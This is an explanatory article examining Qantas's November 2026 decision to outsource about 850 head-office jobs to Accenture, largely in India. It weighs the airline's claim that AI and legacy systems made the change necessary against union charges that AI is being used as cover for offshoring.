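# Union challenges to Qantas's claim that AI drove its 850 job cuts

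## The job cuts, the Accenture deal and the parties to the dispute

On Tuesday 10 November 2026, Qantas, Australia's largest airline, announced that it would hand part of its office work to the consulting company Accenture under a multi-year agreement. The change affects about 850 jobs in Australia, and Accenture's teams in India will do most of the transferred work. Qantas's chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, explained the decision to staff largely by pointing to how quickly technology and artificial intelligence (AI) are changing business.

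Two union bodies reject or doubt that explanation. The Australian Services Union (ASU), which represents the affected workers, accused Qantas of using AI as an excuse to shift jobs to India, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national federation of unions, has voiced a similar worry about employers in general. In a statement in Australian Aviation's *‘Keep your word’* (2026), the ASU said Qantas had assured employees in August that it had no plan to offshore Australian jobs. The union wants the airline to honour that assurance.

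### What Qantas announced

Hudson emailed the news to staff, and Qantas announced it publicly in a statement. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026), an agency report based on the statement, says Qantas and Accenture have entered a "multi-year strategic partnership" to modernise the airline's back-end systems, the software, processes and data that passengers never see. International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026) gives the term as seven years, attributing the figure to Qantas.

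The jobs are in corporate functions, the office work that supports the airline. Finance, procurement, marketing and "people", Qantas's name for human resources, come first. Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026) placed the jobs at the head office in Mascot, Sydney, and drew on an internal memo in which Qantas proposed to "simplify" parts of its corporate function and "reduce duplication".

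The 850 jobs are about three per cent of Qantas's Australian workforce, which Xinhua put at 28,000. The share of office jobs affected must be higher, because the cuts fall on office staff and the 28,000 also includes flight crew and airport workers. The New Daily reported that flight attendants and pilots were unlikely to be affected. International Business Times said the cuts fell on head-office functions and not on flight crew, pilots or airport workers.

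Qantas expects the first wave of changes to be in place by mid-2027 but has set no firm end date for the rest, which Hudson told staff would follow "over coming years". AFP's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace* (2026) reported instead that the cuts would begin in the middle of 2027. The difference matters to staff in the finance team because, under Qantas's timetable, some jobs could end earlier than AFP reported.

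How much of the work will leave Australia is less clear than the headlines suggest. Xinhua reported that some corporate services will move to Accenture, which will do most of that work in India and some in Australia. "Most" is therefore a share of the services Accenture takes on, not of the 850 jobs, although several reports came close to treating it as the latter. The New Daily wrote that most of the roles would go to India. *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, went further and reported that Accenture's Indian teams would deliver most of Qantas's back-office functions. AFP kept closer to what the airline had disclosed and wrote that an "unspecified number" of roles would go to India.

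Qantas said that automation and AI would further transform the services over time, once Accenture was providing them. International Business Times reported that neither company has said how many of the 850 roles automation will replace and how many will simply move. Qantas has also not disclosed the contract's value or the savings it expects.

When Qantas announced the cuts, it had not decided what would happen to any particular worker. It said it would first consult the affected employees and their unions, which means informing them of a major change, discussing it with them and considering their views. Consultation does not by itself give them a veto. Hudson said Qantas would find people other roles in the group where it could, including new roles it is creating in Australia, and would offer retraining and other support.

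The people affected already knew something about the plan. Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports* had covered an August newspaper report that up to 1,000 roles could go to India under a scheme named Project iQ.

### The companies and the unions

Qantas was founded in the Queensland outback in 1920. *Airline Partnership Executive*, a Qantas job advertisement, describes a group that carries passengers and freight under two airline brands, Qantas and the budget carrier Jetstar. The wider group matters here because a worker who loses a job in one part of it may find one in another.

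Qantas is profitable, but its profits have recently fallen. According to *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026), by the Australian national news agency AAP, revenue rose 7.1 per cent to A$25.5 billion in the 2025–26 financial year, while underlying profit before tax fell 13.8 per cent to A$2.1 billion. Net profit fell by nearly a fifth, to about A$1.3 billion. Expensive jet fuel reduced the year's profit by A$420 million, and Qantas cancelled a planned A$150 million share buyback. With net profit still above a billion dollars, Qantas is not cutting jobs to survive, but a fuel bill far over budget gives it a reason to look for savings with or without AI.

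Accenture is a large international consulting company that advises clients on technology and takes over entire parts of their work. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people*, described it as pivotal to American corporations' adoption of AI. At the time, Accenture was reorganising its own workforce around AI and letting go of employees who lacked the right AI skills. Information Age noted that Accenture has also struck deals with other large organisations to automate their business processes and provide technology services from offshore locations. It formed a joint venture in Australia with the telecommunications company Telstra.

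The Accenture contract does little to show whether AI drove the job cuts, because a company might well hire Accenture either to rebuild its office systems around AI or to have the same work done at lower wages.

Qantas is consulting the ASU, a union that International Business Times described as representing many white-collar airline staff. The ASU arranged to meet its Qantas members on the day of the announcement. Scott Cowen, its assistant national secretary, and Angus McFarland, its secretary for New South Wales, where the Mascot office is, have done most of the public speaking. Both have said the union aims to save as many of the jobs as possible, and Cowen added that every affected worker should have a real choice about their future at the airline.

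The ACTU is a federation that speaks for the union movement as a whole, and it is interested in Qantas partly because of what other employers may do next. In *The AI layoff question*, Duneja (2026) reported that ACTU secretary Melissa Donnelly was concerned about companies using technology to justify smaller workforces without enough accountability. Her concern was about companies in general, whereas the ASU has accused Qantas directly.

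### The basic terms

Much of the argument depends on loosely used terms, and two of them, outsourcing and offshoring, are easily confused. *Outsourcing* means paying another company, in any country, to do work that a firm's own employees did. Qantas is outsourcing when it pays Accenture to do finance work that Qantas employees used to do. *Offshoring* means moving work to another country, whether to the firm's own staff or to a contractor, as when marketing work moves from Mascot to an Accenture team in India.

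Most of the work in this deal is both outsourced and offshored, but the services that Accenture provides from within Australia are only outsourced. If Qantas had opened its own office in India and hired staff there, that would have been offshoring without outsourcing. The distinction matters here because the assurance that the ASU says Qantas gave in August concerned offshoring.

*Redundancy* is the ending of a person's employment because the employer no longer needs its own staff to do that job. A procurement officer at Qantas could become redundant because Accenture had taken over the purchasing, even though someone still has to do it. *Redeployment* is moving a worker whose job is ending into another job in the same group, as would happen if Qantas found that officer a position at Jetstar. Redeployed workers stay employed, so the number of people who lose their employment could be lower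 than 850.

*AI washing* is attributing job cuts to AI when the main cause is something else, such as cost cutting or offshoring. The ASU's charge that Qantas is using AI as an excuse to send jobs to India amounts to an accusation of AI washing. Jose and Chen (2026) reported in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* that, according to unions and experts, the country's blue-chip companies increasingly invoke AI while they cut jobs and move work abroad.

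The definition is narrower than it may look, because it concerns the main cause of the cuts. A company can sincerely adopt AI and still be AI washing if it would have cut the same jobs anyway to save on wages. Moving work to India does not prove AI washing either, since a company might have to reorganise its work in order to automate it, and might reasonably choose a contractor with staff in India to do both. Proving AI washing requires evidence of why the company acted, and the destination of the work is only part of that evidence.

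### "Cut", "affected" and "outsourced"

The reports of 10 November all give the figure of 850 jobs but differ in how they describe what would happen to them. AFP reported that Qantas would "cut" the jobs, Xinhua reported that the deal would "affect" them, and Australian Aviation used "outsourcing" in its headline. Information Age used "axe", "cut" and "impacted" for the same roles in a single article. AAP opened with "nearly 1000 jobs" before giving the figure of 850. The round number is imprecise and easy to confuse with the 1,000 roles in the August reports about Project iQ.

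A job cut removes a position from the company's payroll, but the term doesn't specify what happens to the work. A reader who sees it next to "AI", as in AFP's headline, may well picture software doing what 850 people used to do. The term also suggests dismissal, which is more than Qantas has announced. AAP wrote that the airline would shed the positions "including through mass redundancies", which allows for other outcomes. The New Daily described the email to staff as outlining "the mass redundancies", which leaves much less room for them. Neither report presents "mass redundancies" as a quotation from Qantas.

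"Affected" is the most cautious of these words and the least informative. It covers workers who lose their jobs, workers who move to other jobs and, on a generous reading, workers who keep the same job with different duties. That breadth is defensible before consultation, when nobody can yet say how many people will end up in each group, but it also suits an employer. Australian Aviation reported more plainly, from the internal memo, that Qantas intends to remove 850 local jobs.

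"Outsourced" implies, by contrast, that the work continues and another company's employees do it. Qantas has described much of the work this way, but it has said only that some services will move to Accenture, and it has not said how many Accenture employees will provide them. The 850 job cuts in Australia may create fewer than 850 jobs in India if Qantas and Accenture remove duplicated tasks as they redesign the office work, and later automation could reduce the number further.

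## Qantas's case that technology and AI make the change necessary

Qantas has to explain why new technology requires a change in who does the work if another company's employees will still do much of it. Hudson argues that Qantas's office systems are old and poorly connected, while other companies are rebuilding their operations around AI, and that Qantas cannot catch up fast enough alone.

### Hudson's message to staff

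Hudson's argument in the email was financial. AAP quoted it as saying the changes were about "modernising the technology behind our business and becoming more efficient" so that Qantas could keep investing in its customers, its people and its future. AFP noted that Qantas was about to begin what it calls the largest fleet renewal in its history, with up to 31 new aircraft due this financial year after 17 last year, and high fuel costs have already cut into its profit. On this reasoning, Qantas can spend what it saves in the finance department on new aircraft.

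Qantas therefore stated efficiency as an aim from the first day. That complicates the charge of AI washing, because Qantas never presented AI as its only reason. Hudson did not say how much each reason mattered.

In the public statement, Hudson called the scale and speed of change "unprecedented and unlike anything businesses have seen in generations", Information Age reported. She said leading organisations were already "well progressed" in using technology and AI to completely transform how they work, and that Qantas could not stand still.

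She did not name those organisations in the passages that the press quoted, but she could have pointed to a domestic rival, Virgin Australia. *Qantas to embrace AI in 2026, says Hudson* (Nelson, 2026) reports that Virgin announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 to use ChatGPT in its dealings with customers and staff. Airlines compete hard on price, so one that runs its back office for less can charge lower fares or keep more profit. An airline that starts late also stays behind for years if a rebuild takes that long.

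A company that waits may get better AI tools for less money, because the tools keep improving. Waiting helps less with the preparation, because sorting out decades of old software takes a long time whichever AI product the company uses. That preparation is most of what Qantas says it is buying first.

### How old systems get in the way of automation

Qantas, like every airline, runs on technology that has built up over decades. Hudson said it has more than 1,000 legacy applications, which are old programs still in daily use. Prokerala's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026) quoted her as saying that these applications were not built to connect with one another and had become steadily harder to maintain.

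Suppose a caterer sends Qantas an invoice, and the order is in a purchasing program, the delivery record is in another program at the airport, and the caterer's bank details are in the finance system. Each program has its own code for the caterer, and one has an old address. An experienced clerk knows all three records refer to the same firm, checks that the food arrived, and pays. Software can automate this only if it can reach all three programs and somebody has settled which record is right.

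Connecting the programs one by one soon becomes impractical. A thousand applications make 499,500 possible pairs. Most pairs never need to exchange data, but engineers have to build and maintain a link for each pair that does. With a shared data platform, a central store that holds one agreed version of each record, they need only about one link per application.

Differing procedures cause similar problems. If five departments approve purchases in five ways, an automated system needs five sets of rules, each with its own exceptions. Agreeing on one procedure first and automating that is cheaper. The internal memo's language about simplifying corporate functions and reducing duplication could refer to this technical work, but a company that only wanted a smaller payroll could use the same words.

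This implies that Qantas plans to simplify the processes and data, move the services to Accenture, and then automate them. Qantas has been explicit only that automation comes last. AAP reported that the two companies would redesign and simplify the corporate functions together, so it is unclear how much they will simplify before the work moves.

Qantas says it spends more than A$1 billion a year on technology, about four per cent of last year's revenue. This shows that the airline has not neglected its systems for lack of money. But the figure covers the whole group, and Qantas has not said how much goes to keeping old applications running, so nobody outside the company can tell how much cleaning them up would save.

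The systems argument is plausible and probably the best part of Qantas's case, but it is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. AI agents can now operate old software through its screens, much as a clerk does, so a company can automate some tasks without rebuilding the underlying systems. Conflicting records would still cause errors.

### What Accenture could add

Hudson argued against Qantas doing the rebuilding itself, saying of data and AI skills that "we cannot hire at the pace this work needs". Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026), a critical account of the deal, quoted that remark and reported that she also said Accenture had done the same work for other airlines. A contractor that has already merged one airline's supplier records should make fewer mistakes with another's.

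Accenture will also invest an undisclosed amount upfront in Qantas's data platforms, according to Makhana Mornings' *Qantas–Accenture partnership puts India at centre of corporate service delivery* (2026). Accenture presumably expects to earn this back from its fees over the seven years. The investment appeals to Qantas because the rebuilding can start before the airline has found all the money for it.

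Accenture presents its usefulness as less about software than about helping clients change. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors in 2025 that "it's not the technology that is the biggest barrier", Fortune (2025) reported. Sweet said it was harder to get people to think differently about how to use AI and to manage the change. Sweet was selling that service, and acknowledged on the same call that many companies had found the value of AI underwhelming so far. Still, the point fits Qantas's argument, because a finance department that has worked one way for twenty years may find it hard to redesign itself, particularly if the redesign threatens its own jobs.

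Qantas gave much the same reason in August, before it signed anything. A spokesperson said the airline was looking for ways to "accelerate the use of technology and AI" and was exploring partnerships with companies that could help, according to Australian Aviation's *Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation*. So Hudson did not invent the explanation in November to soften the news of job cuts. But the spokesperson was responding to press reports about offshoring, so the remark is weaker evidence of motive than an internal document from the start of the project would be.

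Novaknown objected that a shortage of AI skills is a reason to buy AI expertise but does not explain moving the procurement desk to India. Qantas could answer that whoever will automate a process should run it first. The people who handle the invoices see every exception, and a contractor that controls the whole service can change it without negotiating with another company's managers. Accenture also has an incentive to automate if Qantas pays a fixed price for each service, because it keeps the savings, but has an incentive not to if Qantas pays for the number of people assigned. The companies have not disclosed which payment arrangement they use.

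Even on the favourable assumption, this answer explains why Accenture should run the services but not why most of the work should be done in India. Hudson gave no technical reason for that location in the reported parts of her email and statement.

### What Qantas claimed about AI

Qantas said the transferred services would "in time be transformed further with automation and AI", though some headlines suggested that software was replacing 850 people. At least three claims about AI and these jobs are circulating, and Qantas made only two of them.

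Qantas did not claim that AI already does the jobs. Its plan suggests that AI does not, because Qantas would not need to pay a contractor's employees to run its accounts if software could do it.

Qantas did claim that AI will do part of the work later, but it gave no date, no list of tasks and, as EconoTimes' *Qantas Says Accenture Deal Is Expected to Affect About 850 Roles* (2026) pointed out, no breakdown of the affected roles. Makhana Mornings rightly treated any productivity gain as intended, not yet achieved. By the time automation arrives, many of the affected Australians will have left their jobs, and it will replace work done by Accenture's staff. Future automation can therefore explain redundancies in 2027 only if moving the work to Accenture is a necessary step towards it.

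Qantas's case therefore rests mostly on its claim that competition from companies using AI forces it to redesign its office work now. Hudson made this claim outright when she said Qantas would be "fundamentally redesigning" how the work behind the airline gets done, and the line about standing still gives the reason. The claim treats AI as a pressure on the company, so it could be true even if no AI system processes an invoice in the first year. It is also hard to test without knowing which competitors have cut their costs this way, by how much, and why Qantas could not have redesigned the work with its own staff. Hudson's reported comments about hiring partly address the last question, but she is reported to have said almost nothing about the others.

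"AI drove the job cuts" is thus a fair summary of Qantas's position if it means that AI made a reorganisation urgent, but misleading if it means that software has replaced the workers. Qantas did not respond when Reuters asked it about AI washing. Its silence is not an admission, but it leaves the claim vague.

### What Hudson had said about AI before

Hudson had been talking about AI for most of a year by then. Australian Aviation (2026) reported that when Qantas announced a restructure in December 2025, she said the company wanted a chief AI officer "to lead implementation and scaling". Qantas gave the job that month to Rachel Yangoyan, a former head of its regional airline QantasLink.

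In January Hudson told The Australian newspaper that AI would not replace most of the jobs needed to operate an airline, though it would change the way many teams work. Her examples included predictive maintenance, flight planning and human resources, which is now one of the first departments due to be affected by the Accenture deal. She also described a trial at Brisbane Airport in which cameras and AI recorded the roughly 50 tasks needed to prepare an aircraft for its next flight, so that staff could see what caused delays. Her remarks are consistent with the November announcement, because AI could leave pilots' and engineers' jobs in place and still change how the accounts office works.

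In early May 2026, Hudson gave her fullest account of Qantas's results from AI at the Macquarie Australia Conference, an investor event. A team of three had spent four weeks building a tool that combines flight schedules, maintenance records, staff rosters, weather patterns and passengers' connections. Each day it predicts on-time performance and directs the operations centre and airport teams. *Union demands answers on Qantas AI plans* (Nelson, 2026) quotes Hudson as saying the tool had brought "three to four points of on-time performance improvement since it started". If these are percentage points, an airline that used to run 75 flights in 100 on time, for example, would now run 78 or 79.

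That is a large gain for such a small project, if the tool caused it. But the figure is Hudson's own, and the quoted remarks include no comparison with airports or months without the tool. Punctuality also depends on the weather and the schedule.

The example supports Qantas's point about disconnected systems, since the tool's value came from joining records that Qantas had kept apart. It also helps the unions, because three people did the work in a month, apparently without handing a department to anyone else. Qantas can fairly reply that one prediction tool is a much smaller job than rebuilding the finance, procurement and human resources systems together. The tool is not evidence that AI can do office work, because it helps staff run flights and does not pay suppliers or recruit anyone.

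At the same conference Hudson said it was wrong to think that AI's value came "only through headcount reduction", and also cited better revenue and operations. Her wording left room for job cuts. The Australian's *Qantas Unveils Major AI Plan to Boost Revenue* (2026) reported that she refused to rule out further losses, and the ASU wrote to her within days to ask what the plans meant for staff. Earlier in the year Qantas had denied that a round of head-office cuts was an attempt to replace workers with AI. Its explanation for job cuts has therefore shifted from denying AI's role to presenting AI as a main reason. The Accenture deal may be different because it is tied to a technology programme, as the earlier cuts apparently were not, but Qantas has not explained the difference.

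### The Adelaide centre and the offer of other jobs

Qantas also points to technology jobs it is creating in Australia. Its Product Innovation Centre in Adelaide, backed by the South Australian government, "is projected to be home to more than 420 highly-skilled technology roles" over three years, according to the company statement quoted in iTnews' *Qantas builds digital and AI centre in Adelaide*. Qantas planned to open the centre in March 2026, but in August a spokesman said it was still a month from opening, according to The Nightly's *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin*.

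The centre makes the company's strategy more coherent. Its designers, software engineers and data specialists will work on what passengers see, from booking to baggage collection, and Qantas describes this as bringing a critical capability in-house. An airline might sensibly keep that work and outsource its accounting, where few customers would notice the difference. The hiring target also makes Hudson's complaint about recruitment less significant, since 420 roles over three years is about 140 a year, and Qantas wants those people for other work.

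The Adelaide centre is a less promising source of new jobs for the 850 workers. Qantas announced the centre a year before the Accenture deal, so it did not create the roles to absorb them. The jobs are in a different state from the Mascot head office, and most require skills that a procurement officer or accounts clerk does not have.

Hudson has offered to redeploy affected staff only "where possible", and Australian law would require Qantas to consider some redeployment anyway. Novaknown noted that the airline has not said how many people it will redeploy, and it may not know before consultation. The number will depend largely on which jobs are open. Qantas says it will hire thousands more people in Australia. However, the recent hiring it has described is mainly of pilots, cabin crew and engineers, and few marketing managers could move into those jobs without long retraining.

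Early in 2026 Hudson promised that Qantas would be "a net employer of Australians" up to 2030, but warned that the mix of employees might change as technology arrived. Capital Brief's *‘We are growing’* reported a planned expansion of 8,500 people, ten times the number of jobs now affected. Qantas could keep that promise and still find places for very few of the 850 workers.

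## The unions' case that AI is a cover for offshoring

The unions start from Qantas's own statement that people, most of them in India, will still do much of the transferred work once Accenture takes it over. They argue that if an accounts team in India will pay Qantas's caterers, AI has not taken the jobs of the people in Mascot who pay them now. Jose and Chen reported the unions' view that lower-paid employees offshore, not AI, are replacing Australian workers.

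Three officials made most of the unions' public case within about two days. On 10 November McFarland called the decision "absolutely outrageous", and Cowen said staff were owed an explanation. By 12 November the ASU had also accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", and Donnelly had spoken for the ACTU. The reports by Jose and Chen, Information Age and The New Daily quote no other union at Qantas, including the Transport Workers' Union, which represents many of its ground staff. This may only be because reporters did not ask them, since the cuts fall on office workers, whom the ASU represents.

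The officials' statements mix factual claims, forecasts and judgements about fairness. Evidence could show that Qantas moved the jobs to save on wages, but not that a profitable airline ought to keep them in Australia.

### Cheaper workers, same work

The claim that lower-paid workers abroad will do the jobs has several parts, some much better supported than others. Qantas has conceded that much of the work will continue. Cowen relied on this when he said the airline had just told hundreds of staff that people overseas would do most of their work.

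The unions gave no wage figures in their reported statements, though office workers in India usually earn less than office workers in Sydney. But Qantas will pay Accenture's fee, which has to cover Accenture's managers, upfront investment and profit as well as the Indian wages. Qantas will therefore save less than the gap in pay, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much less without the contract price.

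The unions also need to show that cheap labour is the reason for the deal and not just a feature of it. Their case for this is a reasonable inference. Without the AI, the plan would look like the outsourcing deals that large companies have signed for decades, and it could still pay for itself. If the labour were no cheaper, Qantas would be paying a contractor Australian wages plus a margin to do the same work, while it waited for automation that has no announced date. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, has similarly questioned why the work has to move before AI can transform it.

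Qantas can answer that the second version might still be worth buying if Accenture can rebuild the systems faster. The unions' inference does not rule that out, but Qantas still has to explain why it chose India, and Hudson's reported remarks do not explain that.

### What "launder" accuses Qantas of

The ASU argues that Qantas's saving comes from cheaper labour, and that attributing it to AI makes it look more respectable.

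A company could gain a good deal by attributing offshoring to AI. If executives say they have found cheaper workers, they have plainly made a choice, and staff, customers and politicians can ask them to defend it. AI sounds more like an outside force affecting every company at once, so an executive who responds to it seems prudent. Hudson's line that standing still was "not an option" has this effect whether or not she intended it, because it presents the decision as having no alternative and therefore needing no defence.

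Donnelly's statement to Reuters concerned this loss of responsibility. She said unions saw a risk that employers would treat AI "simply as a cover to cut Australian jobs" and never have to answer for it. She mentioned Qantas only in her next remark, where she named it alongside the big banks and called for transparency and "genuine consultation" when employers make such decisions. Her wording is more careful than that of the ASU, which made a factual claim about Qantas's motives. Her statement is closer to a warning about what companies in general might do, combined with a judgement about what they owe their workers.

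The ASU's version needs more evidence, and the union has offered little in public. Its reported statements cite no internal costing and no account from anyone who took part in the decision. Its evidence is circumstantial. The work is going to a cheaper country, the automation comes later, and Qantas is under pressure from fuel costs. Those facts fit the claim that AI is a cover for offshoring, but they also fit a company that wanted both new technology and lower costs.

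Hudson's open mention of efficiency weakens the charge somewhat, because a company trying to hide a cost motive would have done better to leave it out. The ASU could reply that a company can mention efficiency and still use AI as a cover by emphasising it more, and that Hudson's most memorable lines were about AI.

Cowen said Qantas told the union directly in August that it had no plan to offshore any jobs. Even if Qantas did rule out offshoring, and should have kept to that position after circumstances changed, this would not show what caused the cuts, because a company can go back on its word for a genuine technological reason. The assurance matters to the unions' case mainly because workers who believe Qantas misled them in August have less reason to accept its account of its motives in November.

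### Skills and the example to other employers

McFarland mainly objected to Australia losing skills as well as jobs. In The New Daily, he said the decision should be "chilling" to all Australians because it sent both offshore "at our national airline". According to the same report, the ASU objected that Qantas had not invested locally in the technology instead.

Part of this is fact, since the people who learn how Qantas's finances work will increasingly be Accenture's employees in India. The rest is a forecast that Australia will be worse off for it. McFarland is not reported to have given evidence for the forecast, but a plausible argument is that an office that stops running its own accounts also stops training junior accountants. If the contract goes badly in year five, few people in Australia may still know how Qantas's purchasing works, which would give Accenture an advantage when the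 two companies negotiate a new price.

Automation could strengthen the argument, even though software would eventually make some of these skills less valuable anyway. Somebody has to learn which tasks an AI agent can do unsupervised, which exceptions it mishandles and how to check its work, and people mostly learn this by running a process while they automate it. Under the Accenture deal, many of the people gaining that experience will be in India. If Hudson is right that AI is about to transform office work, the skills they learn may be more valuable to keep than the ones software replaces.

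The University of Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring*, published in June 2026, well before the Accenture deal, gives the worry some support from outside the unions. It argued that companies have sent call centres and routine processing abroad for decades, but now also move technology development, AI, analytics, cybersecurity and finance, which help them innovate and compete. It acknowledged that job numbers for individual companies are hard to give, partly because some of the news came from leaks. Qantas's list of affected departments only partly fits this pattern. Finance is on both lists, but much of the work in a finance or procurement department is routine processing, which companies have long sent abroad.

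Qantas can cite the Adelaide centre as local investment in technology, but the centre works on passenger services, so it does not address the complaint about back-office skills.

McFarland went too far when he said that "no Australian benefits from this". Qantas's shareholders may benefit, passengers may too if Qantas uses some of the saving to lower fares, and some of Accenture's work will stay in Australia. He would have a stronger case if he argued that the gains will be spread thinly or go to investors, while a few hundred families in Sydney bear most of the loss.

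McFarland and Cowen both predicted that other employers would follow. "If they can get away with it, anyone can," McFarland said. Qantas is a famous company that depends on public goodwill, so if it suffers no penalty, less exposed companies will expect none. Cowen told Reuters that the ASU expected more cost cutting and a "race to the bottom" if corporate Australia "continues to copy this failed tactic", which implies that other companies were already using it before Qantas did.

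The two forecasts imply different effects from stopping this deal, which could matter greatly if Qantas is the test case. If Qantas is following others, stopping the deal would save jobs there but might change little elsewhere. Cowen's phrase "failed tactic" is puzzling, because companies do not usually rush to copy something that fails. He may have meant that offshoring fails workers and customers while it pays executives, but he gives no example of a failure in the quoted remark.

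### Who should pay for new technology

On the day of the announcement, Cowen said that "the cost of technology change should not be borne by the workers" who had kept the airline running for years. He also said that sending more jobs overseas was "not in the spirit of Australia", using Qantas's advertising slogan against it. Both remarks are value judgements that no data about AI could disprove.

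When a new system lowers a company's costs, the company decides who shares in the gain. Shareholders usually receive some of it and customers perhaps some, while the people whose jobs disappear get a redundancy payment and have to look for work. Cowen argues that long service gives those workers a stronger claim to the gain than this. People who accept that can still disagree about whether the company should keep the jobs, make more generous payments, or offer retraining before a job ends instead of after.

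Companies usually reply that if every change had to leave every worker unharmed, they would change too slowly and end up employing fewer people. This argument is strongest when a company is fighting to survive. Qantas is not, and it can afford to treat the affected staff well, though that does not oblige it to keep work in-house permanently.

This part of the unions' case does not depend on the accusation that Qantas is using AI as a cover for offshoring. If Qantas's explanation were entirely true, Cowen's point about who bears the burden would apply more directly, because technology really would be the reason for the job cuts.

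### Whether the charge fits what the unions say about AI

The unions do not deny that AI is changing work. On 10 November, Cowen said it was "having a huge impact on workers across the country". Six months earlier, he had written to Hudson about her remarks to investors. *Union sends ‘please explain’ letter to Qantas over AI strategy* (Nelson, 2026) quoted his conclusion that AI deployment at Qantas was "not speculative".

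In its October submission to parliament's joint select committee on AI, the ASU also reported that 51.3 per cent of members it surveyed expected AI to change their role significantly within three years, up from 39.9 per cent in 2025. Almost half ranked fear of job replacement among their top three concerns about AI, according to *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026). The survey covers union members, who may be more worried than other workers, and it measures their expectations rather than what has happened to them. It has no findings specific to Qantas. Still, by submitting these figures, the union treated AI's effect on work as a real concern.

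Donnelly made a similar case to the same committee days before the Qantas announcement. Sugue (2026), in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*, reported her argument that current rules leave workers exposed to job losses and surveillance and do too little to stop companies training AI on their work without proper consent.

This is consistent with the charge that AI is a cover for offshoring, because AI can be transforming work across the country without being the main reason Qantas is moving these 850 jobs. The greater AI's effects are elsewhere, the more believable it is as an excuse.

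Cowen's comment about the cost of technology change is harder to reconcile with the charge. If Qantas is moving the jobs because labour is cheaper in India, the affected workers are losing them to offshoring, and technology has little to do with it. The ACTU's media release of 10 November, *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, has the same difficulty. It said Qantas was cutting and outsourcing 850 jobs "as the company accelerates its use of AI", and presented this as another reason for the AI rules the government had announced that day. It also criticised big companies for using AI to cut jobs, intensify work and degrade its quality. But if AI is only a cover at Qantas, a law about AI might do little for these workers, who would need protection against offshoring.

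The unions could resolve this by arguing in the alternative. They could say that Qantas should share the gains and give workers a say in how it uses the technology if AI is the reason for the cuts, and stop giving AI as the reason if it is not. That position would be consistent and probably stronger than the laundering charge alone, because it does not require the unions to prove a motive. In their reported remarks, though, the officials moved between the two arguments without presenting them as alternatives.

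The ASU's position in February, when Qantas ended 30 head-office roles in Mascot, also complicates its case. *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI* (Croft, 2026) reported that the union said it had heard AI would replace those roles. *Qantas faces union backlash following allegations of AI replacing terminated staff* (Cyber Daily, 2026) named McFarland as the source of that account. Qantas denied it and said it was simplifying its management structure. By November, Qantas was blaming AI for job cuts and the union was disputing that explanation.

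The two rounds of cuts were different, and AI could have played a large part in one and a small part in the other, so the ASU's differing explanations could both be right. The union may still favour explanations that make Qantas look worse, since it campaigns for its members. Qantas also changed its account, and staff can reasonably ask to see the reasoning behind the second version.

### What the ASU asked Qantas to do

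The union's most far-reaching demand, reported by Australian Aviation, was that Qantas "keep its commitment" of August. Taken literally, this would stop all the offshoring and leave little of the announced Accenture deal. Cowen described a more modest priority, keeping "as many of these jobs as possible in Australia". In August, when the plan had only been reported in the press, the ASU had called on Qantas to rule out offshoring altogether and promised to "fight for every job", according to Australian Aviation. Cowen's later wording allows for a negotiated result in which some of the jobs go, which is probably realistic now that Qantas has signed a contract.

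The ASU also wants "an honest explanation" of what changed after August. This would be a much smaller concession than keeping the jobs, and it bears most directly on the role of AI. Qantas might say that it had learned something new about what AI could do, which would support Hudson's account, or that Accenture had offered a good price, which would support the union's. It might also say that the plan had existed all along and only needed to be signed.

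Cowen's remaining demand was that every affected worker have "a real choice about their future at the airline". He did not define this in the remarks Information Age reported. At the least, it seems to mean that a worker could either stay in a job they can do or leave with a payment. Qantas's offer of redeployment falls short of that because it depends on which jobs are vacant.

Cowen also did not say in those remarks whether the union would accept Accenture doing the work inside Australia. That would meet the objection to offshoring, but current Qantas staff would still lose their jobs unless Accenture hired them.

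The ACTU's request for "genuine consultation" applies to employers generally, and "genuine" is the important word. Qantas has promised to consult, but it announced the contract first. After such an announcement, workers can influence who leaves, when and on what terms much more easily than whether the work moves at all. The ASU's survey suggests that many employers do not consult workers about AI at all, since only about a third of members reported any consultation specific to it.

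## Is the work being automated, or moved to cheaper workers?

Qantas and the unions agree that the work moves to Accenture first and is automated later. Uri Gal bases his objection on that order. Jose and Chen report that he asked why, if AI is making the jobs redundant, other employees have to take them over first.

### Gal's question and the incentive behind it

Gal answered that the decision looked like conventional outsourcing. He said it showed how AI can help a company justify a restructuring before the technology has raised productivity. His question is a good one because handing work over is slow and expensive. Staff in Mascot have to explain the job to workers in India, and Qantas will probably pay both for a while. If Qantas expected software to be paying its suppliers by mid-2027, it would have little reason to train new people to do it.

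But Hudson's claim requires only a reason to think that moving the work helps to automate it. The question is an objection to a stronger claim, that the software is ready, which she did not make.

Gal also pointed to "real incentives to engage in AI washing". He said a company that cuts jobs to save money may attract criticism, but can look innovative if it presents the same decision as an AI transformation. Some of the business press described the Qantas cuts that way. The Bull's *Qantas Shares Bounce 21% In Four Weeks, As Relief Rally Gathers Pace* (2026) called the contract a "sweeping AI-driven restructuring deal", and Novaknown noted that a column in the Australian Financial Review presented it as a lesson in how AI will kill white-collar jobs. But the day after the announcement, Greens senator Barbara Pocock said she was concerned that big companies were using AI as an excuse to cut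 jobs.

Qantas has an incentive to attribute the job cuts to AI, but that doesn't show whether it is being honest, because an airline with an excellent AI programme would want to talk about it just as much.

### Why a company might move work before automating it

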